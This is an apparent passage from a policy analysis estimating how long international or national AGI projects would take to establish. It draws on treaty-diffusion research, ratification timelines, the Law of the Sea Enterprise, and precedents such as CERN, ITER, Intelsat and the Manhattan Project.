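The American states are useful for studying legal novelty because all fifty can consider the same policy at different times. Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, followed 27 criminal justice policies in the states between 1973 and 2002. They borrowed a list from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who argued that people take up an invention sooner if it is clearly better than what they have, fits their existing habits and is easy to understand. Makse and Volden found that all three attributes affected how likely a state was to adopt a policy.

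Compatibility with past practice is close to what the novelty scale measures, so this result supports Bostrom. Complexity is separate from novelty. Sanders's tax paid only in new shares scores 3, but he can explain it in a sentence. A tax code copied from another country would score 2 and might run to thousands of pages.

The results may not apply equally to every kind of law. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022) tested an earlier claim about complexity and public attention, using a database that combines several collections of state policies. Public attention sped up adoption less when a policy was complex, but the strength of this effect varied considerably between collections.

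Money and party politics also affect adoption. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) finds that states adopt policies faster when the federal government offers incentives. In 1984, for example, Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had a minimum age of 21. Since about 2000, party control has been the best predictor of which states copy a policy. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their frontier AI laws.

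### Copied treaties still take years

Treaty negotiators copy heavily from earlier agreements. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) compared the English texts of 211 trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009, using software that looked for runs of at least five identical words. The median agreement took 69 per cent of its text from a single earlier one. Canada's agreement with Peru contains lists for Colombia, with which Canada was negotiating at the same time. According to the abstract of the published study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least 100 agreements took 80 per cent or more from one source.

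Even with this copying, trade negotiations often last three to five years, according to Allee and Elsig. The United States had plenty of its own agreements to copy when it negotiated with Panama, but it still took more than three years to reach a deal, and Congress took another four to approve it.

One reason may be that Allee and Elsig mostly left out the annexes, which contain the tariff lists. Negotiators can quickly copy an article on settling disputes but still spend years negotiating tariffs on goods such as beef. An AGI consortium could similarly take most of its text from the Intelsat agreements and still be delayed by negotiations over each member's votes and payments.

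After signature, governments still have to ratify. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, from a group that works on intellectual property, gives the time from agreement to entry into force for 50 international agreements:

| Type | Agreements | Median ratifications required | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 29 | 5 | 3.56 years |
| Other | 21 | 20 | 1.86 years |

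The agreements that needed more ratifications entered into force faster, so a high threshold doesn't necessarily cause a long delay. But these averages can't include treaties that never enter into force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, for example, still isn't in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, haven't ratified it.

How much a treaty demands seems to affect the speed of adoption more than how new it is. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* finds that, between 1976 and 2020, states were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation. Domestic politics can also delay a treaty after governments have signed it, as *Delayed ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2013) examines for investment treaties. In 2012 Senator Rand Paul was blocking three tax treaties,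 although a lobbyist for the treaties called the disputed wording boilerplate. The one with Switzerland took ten years to enter into force.

*Delayed Ratification* (2011), a draft of Haftel and Thompson's study, notes that nearly a hundred states signed the Kyoto Protocol after talks ended in 1997, but that ratifications came slowly. The protocol entered into force in 2005. The Paris Agreement of 2015 also needed 55 ratifications, from countries with at least 55 per cent of global emissions, and got them within a year. Kyoto set fixed limits, as the Montreal Protocol had, whereas Paris let countries choose their own targets and didn't legally require them to meet those targets. Kyoto took longer despite its more familiar design, probably because it demanded more. A treaty limiting AI training would have the same disadvantage compared with one that only founded a laboratory, even though both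 score 2.

### Borrowed law that doesn't fit

A copied law can also work badly after a country adopts it. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) studied 49 countries. Ten, including England, France and the United States, had developed their own legal systems. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Some adapted the foreign law or already knew its basic principles, while others received law that was unfamiliar and poorly suited to local conditions.

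Berkowitz and colleagues found that countries that imported unfamiliar law without adapting it had less effective legal institutions. Familiarity and adaptation predicted how effective a country's institutions were better than whether its law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition. They argue that people have to find a law meaningful before they will use it and demand courts that enforce it. Russia, for example, imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet region, but that law didn't stop systematic violations of shareholders' rights.

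The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because countries that adapted foreign law may have been better governed already. It also covers whole legal systems, and a single clause in an AGI treaty might behave differently. Still, its findings are a reason not to treat a low novelty score as a sign of quality. If China copied Delaware's company law to host an AGI company, the statute would score only a 2, but foreign shareholders would depend on courts that rarely stop the government. Similarly, CERN's duty to publish is more than 70 years old, but it would be dangerous in an AGI laboratory.

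### The Enterprise

The closest precedent for an international company with a claim on private firms' technology is the Enterprise, which was supposed to mine the deep seabed. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the Pacific floor, and many people expected mining them to become profitable soon. From 1973 to 1982 governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention, which covers seabed mining as well as shipping, fishing and territorial waters.

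The Convention set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining, and the Enterprise to mine on the Authority's behalf. A company that wanted a licence had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would license the company to mine one and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country. Member states would lend the Enterprise half the money for its first mine, interest-free, and guarantee its debts for the other half.

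The Enterprise would also need mining technology. If it couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market, licensed companies would have to supply theirs on fair commercial terms. That duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Governments had owned international businesses before, but giving such a business a right to its competitors' technology had no close precedent, so the clause scores 3.

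President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States wouldn't sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His government objected to the compulsory transfer of technology and to limits on seabed production that protected mines on land. It also wanted more influence over the International Seabed Authority's decisions, and disliked a clause that would eventually let three quarters of the members change the mining rules for everyone. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. France and Japan signed but didn't ratify.

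The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and Britain, France and West Germany soon had similar ones, so companies could prepare to mine without the Authority. AI companies could similarly continue outside a consortium that their governments hadn't joined.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed 60 ratifications and got the last one only in November 1993. Almost all came from developing countries, which would have had to pay for the Enterprise, the Convention's international seabed mining company, without most of the richest states. By then the UN secretary-general had been holding talks on a compromise for three years. The General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to 0. It cancelled the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and member states' duty to fund the Enterprise's first mine. It also removed the power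 to amend the mining rules without a member's consent. The Enterprise would have to start with joint ventures, and until then the staff of the International Seabed Authority would do its work.

Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within three years, and the Convention had more than 130 parties by the end of 2000. The United States signed the 1994 agreement. A Senate committee approved the Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts but hadn't agreed on rules for commercial mining by the end of 2025, and the Enterprise, which still exists in law, has never mined anything.

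The 1994 rewrite is some evidence that the novel clauses had kept countries out, since the seabed and most of the governments involved were the same. But the Cold War had ended, and low metal prices had made mining less urgent, so compromise was easier. The clauses were also expensive, and Reagan would probably have opposed compulsory technology transfer even if earlier treaties had included it.

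The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium would face the same problem more severely because it would have a monopoly, whereas the Enterprise would have competed with private mining companies.

### Five projects compared

ITER, the fusion project in France, began with a conversation between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in November 1985. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan started joint design work in 1988. By 1998 they had a detailed design, but they thought it too expensive and asked for one at about half the cost. The United States left soon afterwards and returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined. A dispute over where to build the reactor ended in 2005, when Japan agreed not to host it in return for extra contracts and the right to nominate the first director-general.

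The table compares ITER and the Enterprise with the three usual models for AGI. The grade is for the most novel rule that each project needed before it could start:

| Project | Proposed | Main work started | Full legal force | Parties | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | October 1939 | August 1942 | August 1946 | 1 | 1 |
| CERN | December 1949 | May 1954 | September 1954 | 12 | 2 |
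| Intelsat | Autumn 1960 | August 1964 | February 1973 | 19 at first | 2 |
| ITER | November 1985 | 2007 | October 2007 | 7 | 2 |
| Enterprise | November 1967 | Never | November 1994 | 60 | 3 |

The first date for the Manhattan Project is when Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about atomic bombs, and the last is when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The first date for Intelsat is that of a staff report for Lyndon Johnson, which Forethought identifies as the first call for the government to create a global satellite system. The work date for ITER is when contractors began clearing the site. The figure of 60 parties for the Law of the Sea Convention is the number it needed to enter into force.

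The project that needed the least new law started soonest, and the one with the highest grade never started. This fits Bostrom's claim, but the three projects with a grade of 2 took about 4, 4 and 21 years to start, so something else must explain most of the difference among them.

The number of parties doesn't explain it, since ITER had the fewest of the three. Forethought reports that the United States preferred to negotiate Intelsat with a small group because it expected that to be faster, and it may well have been right. But a small group can still deadlock if each member insists on hosting the project.

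Cost explains more of the delay than legal novelty does. ITER's members rejected one design because of its cost, and Congress had objected to paying for it. The Manhattan Project cost even more relative to the economy of its time, yet it started within three years because the government feared losing a war. High costs seem to delay projects mainly when governments think it is safe to wait.

The North Atlantic Treaty also suggests that urgency affects how quickly states adopt new commitments. It committed the United States to its first peacetime military alliance outside the Americas, a major departure from earlier policy. Twelve governments signed it in April 1949, and because they feared the Soviet Union, they brought it into force less than five months later.

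A nuclear test ban took longer to negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 but couldn't agree on inspections. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they settled on a ban that left out underground tests, the hardest to verify. The final talks took less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force by October. Governments that urgently wanted an AI treaty might also leave out whatever they couldn't check, but that could be most of the training they wanted to ban.

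Novelty may matter most at the ratification stage. ITER's treaty took 11 months from signature to entry into force, CERN's took about 15 and Intelsat's permanent treaty took 18. All three were faster than the median of 1.86 years (about 22 months) in the second row of KEI's figures. The Law of the Sea Convention took almost twelve years. Even at this stage the evidence is uncertain, because the Convention was also much longer than the others and more than 100 governments had signed it, which could explain the delay.

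Five cases are too few to separate these causes properly, but they suggest that delay increases most between levels 1 and 2 of the novelty scale. At level 1, a single official can usually approve the project. Level 2 often requires approval from a legislature or several foreign governments, and each can delay the project for reasons unrelated to its novelty. Going from level 2 to 3 adds delay mainly when the new rule takes money, technology or control from someone whose consent the scheme needs.

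### Starting before the permanent treaty

Governments can avoid much of this delay by starting under a temporary arrangement. CERN began planning under a provisional council, and Intelsat operated under interim agreements for more than eight years.

A second method is provisional application, in which states follow a treaty before it enters into force. ITER's members agreed to do this on the day they signed, so their organisation could start work almost a year early. The 1994 seabed agreement also applied provisionally at first, which let the United States take part in the International Seabed Authority until 1998 without ratifying anything.

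Provisional arrangements can last for decades. In January 1948 the first governments began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally while they waited for a permanent trade organisation. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional agreement governed much of world trade for 47 years.

Provisionally applied treaties can also create binding obligations. Russia signed a 1994 energy treaty and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal nevertheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for destroying their investment. Provisional application could therefore give foreign owners of an AGI project some protection within months, although collecting an award could be hard.

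Executive agreements let an American president move quickly. In September 1940 Roosevelt traded Britain 50 old destroyers for leases on military bases, without asking the Senate. Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016, less than nine months after the talks ended. The country left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so other countries couldn't rely on its participation for long.

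An executive agreement also doesn't guarantee funding. The United States joined ITER this way, and two months after the ITER agreement entered into force, Congress cut the American contribution for 2008 from the $160 million requested to about $11 million. An AGI consortium that relied on an executive agreement could have its headquarters and staff in place and still lose most of its computing budget.

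Starting early has a bigger drawback for AGI than it had for satellites, because AGI might arrive while the weaker members are still waiting for better terms.

### A rough timetable

These estimates measure time from the start of formal preparations, such as a company's first filing, a president's approval of a plan or the first meeting of government negotiators. They assume that the money is available, that no court stops the project and that AGI Corp already has an AI business. Each range comes from only a few precedents, so a real project could easily fall outside it.

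| Scheme | First work | Permanent legal basis | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed AGI company | 6–10 months | 5–7 years for new investment treaties | Anthropic, OpenAI, trade agreements |
| National project with willing companies | 1–3 months | 1–2 years | Genesis Mission, Manhattan Project, Atomic Energy Act |
| EU joint undertaking | 10 months–3 years | 10 months–3 years | EuroHPC |
| Treaty laboratory | 2½–21 years | 3–22 years | CERN, ITER |
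| Treaty company | 6 months–2 years | About 9 years | Intelsat |

The shorter time for the listed company is based on Anthropic's listing, and the longer one on OpenAI's negotiation with state officials. The time for investment treaties is KEI's median of nearly two years added to the three to five years that trade talks often take. The company could sell shares long before the treaties were in place, but investors from countries without one would have weaker protection in the meantime.

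For the national project, the precedents are the Genesis Mission, which took roughly one month to sign up its partners, and the Manhattan Project, which took three months to get a commander and top priority for supplies. A permanent law would take longer. Congress took ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act, and the new commission took control five months after that. If the AI companies refused to cooperate, the government would need a law before it could take their models, so the 1–2 years for legislation would come first.

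CERN took the least time of any treaty laboratory, counting from the first intergovernmental meeting in December 1951. An AGI laboratory that included the United States and China would probably be more like ITER, because its members would be rivals and would have to agree on where to put a very valuable facility. But it might move much faster than ITER if both governments became afraid of continuing alone.

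The six-month estimate for the treaty company is the time Intelsat took between its first talks and its interim agreements. The two-year estimate adds the 15 months between Kennedy's proposal and the Communications Satellite Act, because no American law yet authorises an AGI consortium. A trillion-dollar budget could make the process take much longer.

AISafety.info estimated that the investment models would take "months" to set up and the others "years". "Months" is right for an investment model only if the company can start without treaty protection for its foreign shareholders. The estimate for a national project with willing companies looks too long, because the project could begin before AGI Corp had finished listing its shares. "Years" is reasonable for CERN and Intelsat's permanent treaty, but an interim consortium might start in less than a year.

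A government that wanted to keep the consortium option open could do some of the legal work in advance. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act almost two years before Intelsat existed, without choosing the members or the voting rules. A similar law for AGI would let a president start talks with the authority to join the project, and a company to invest in it, already in place.
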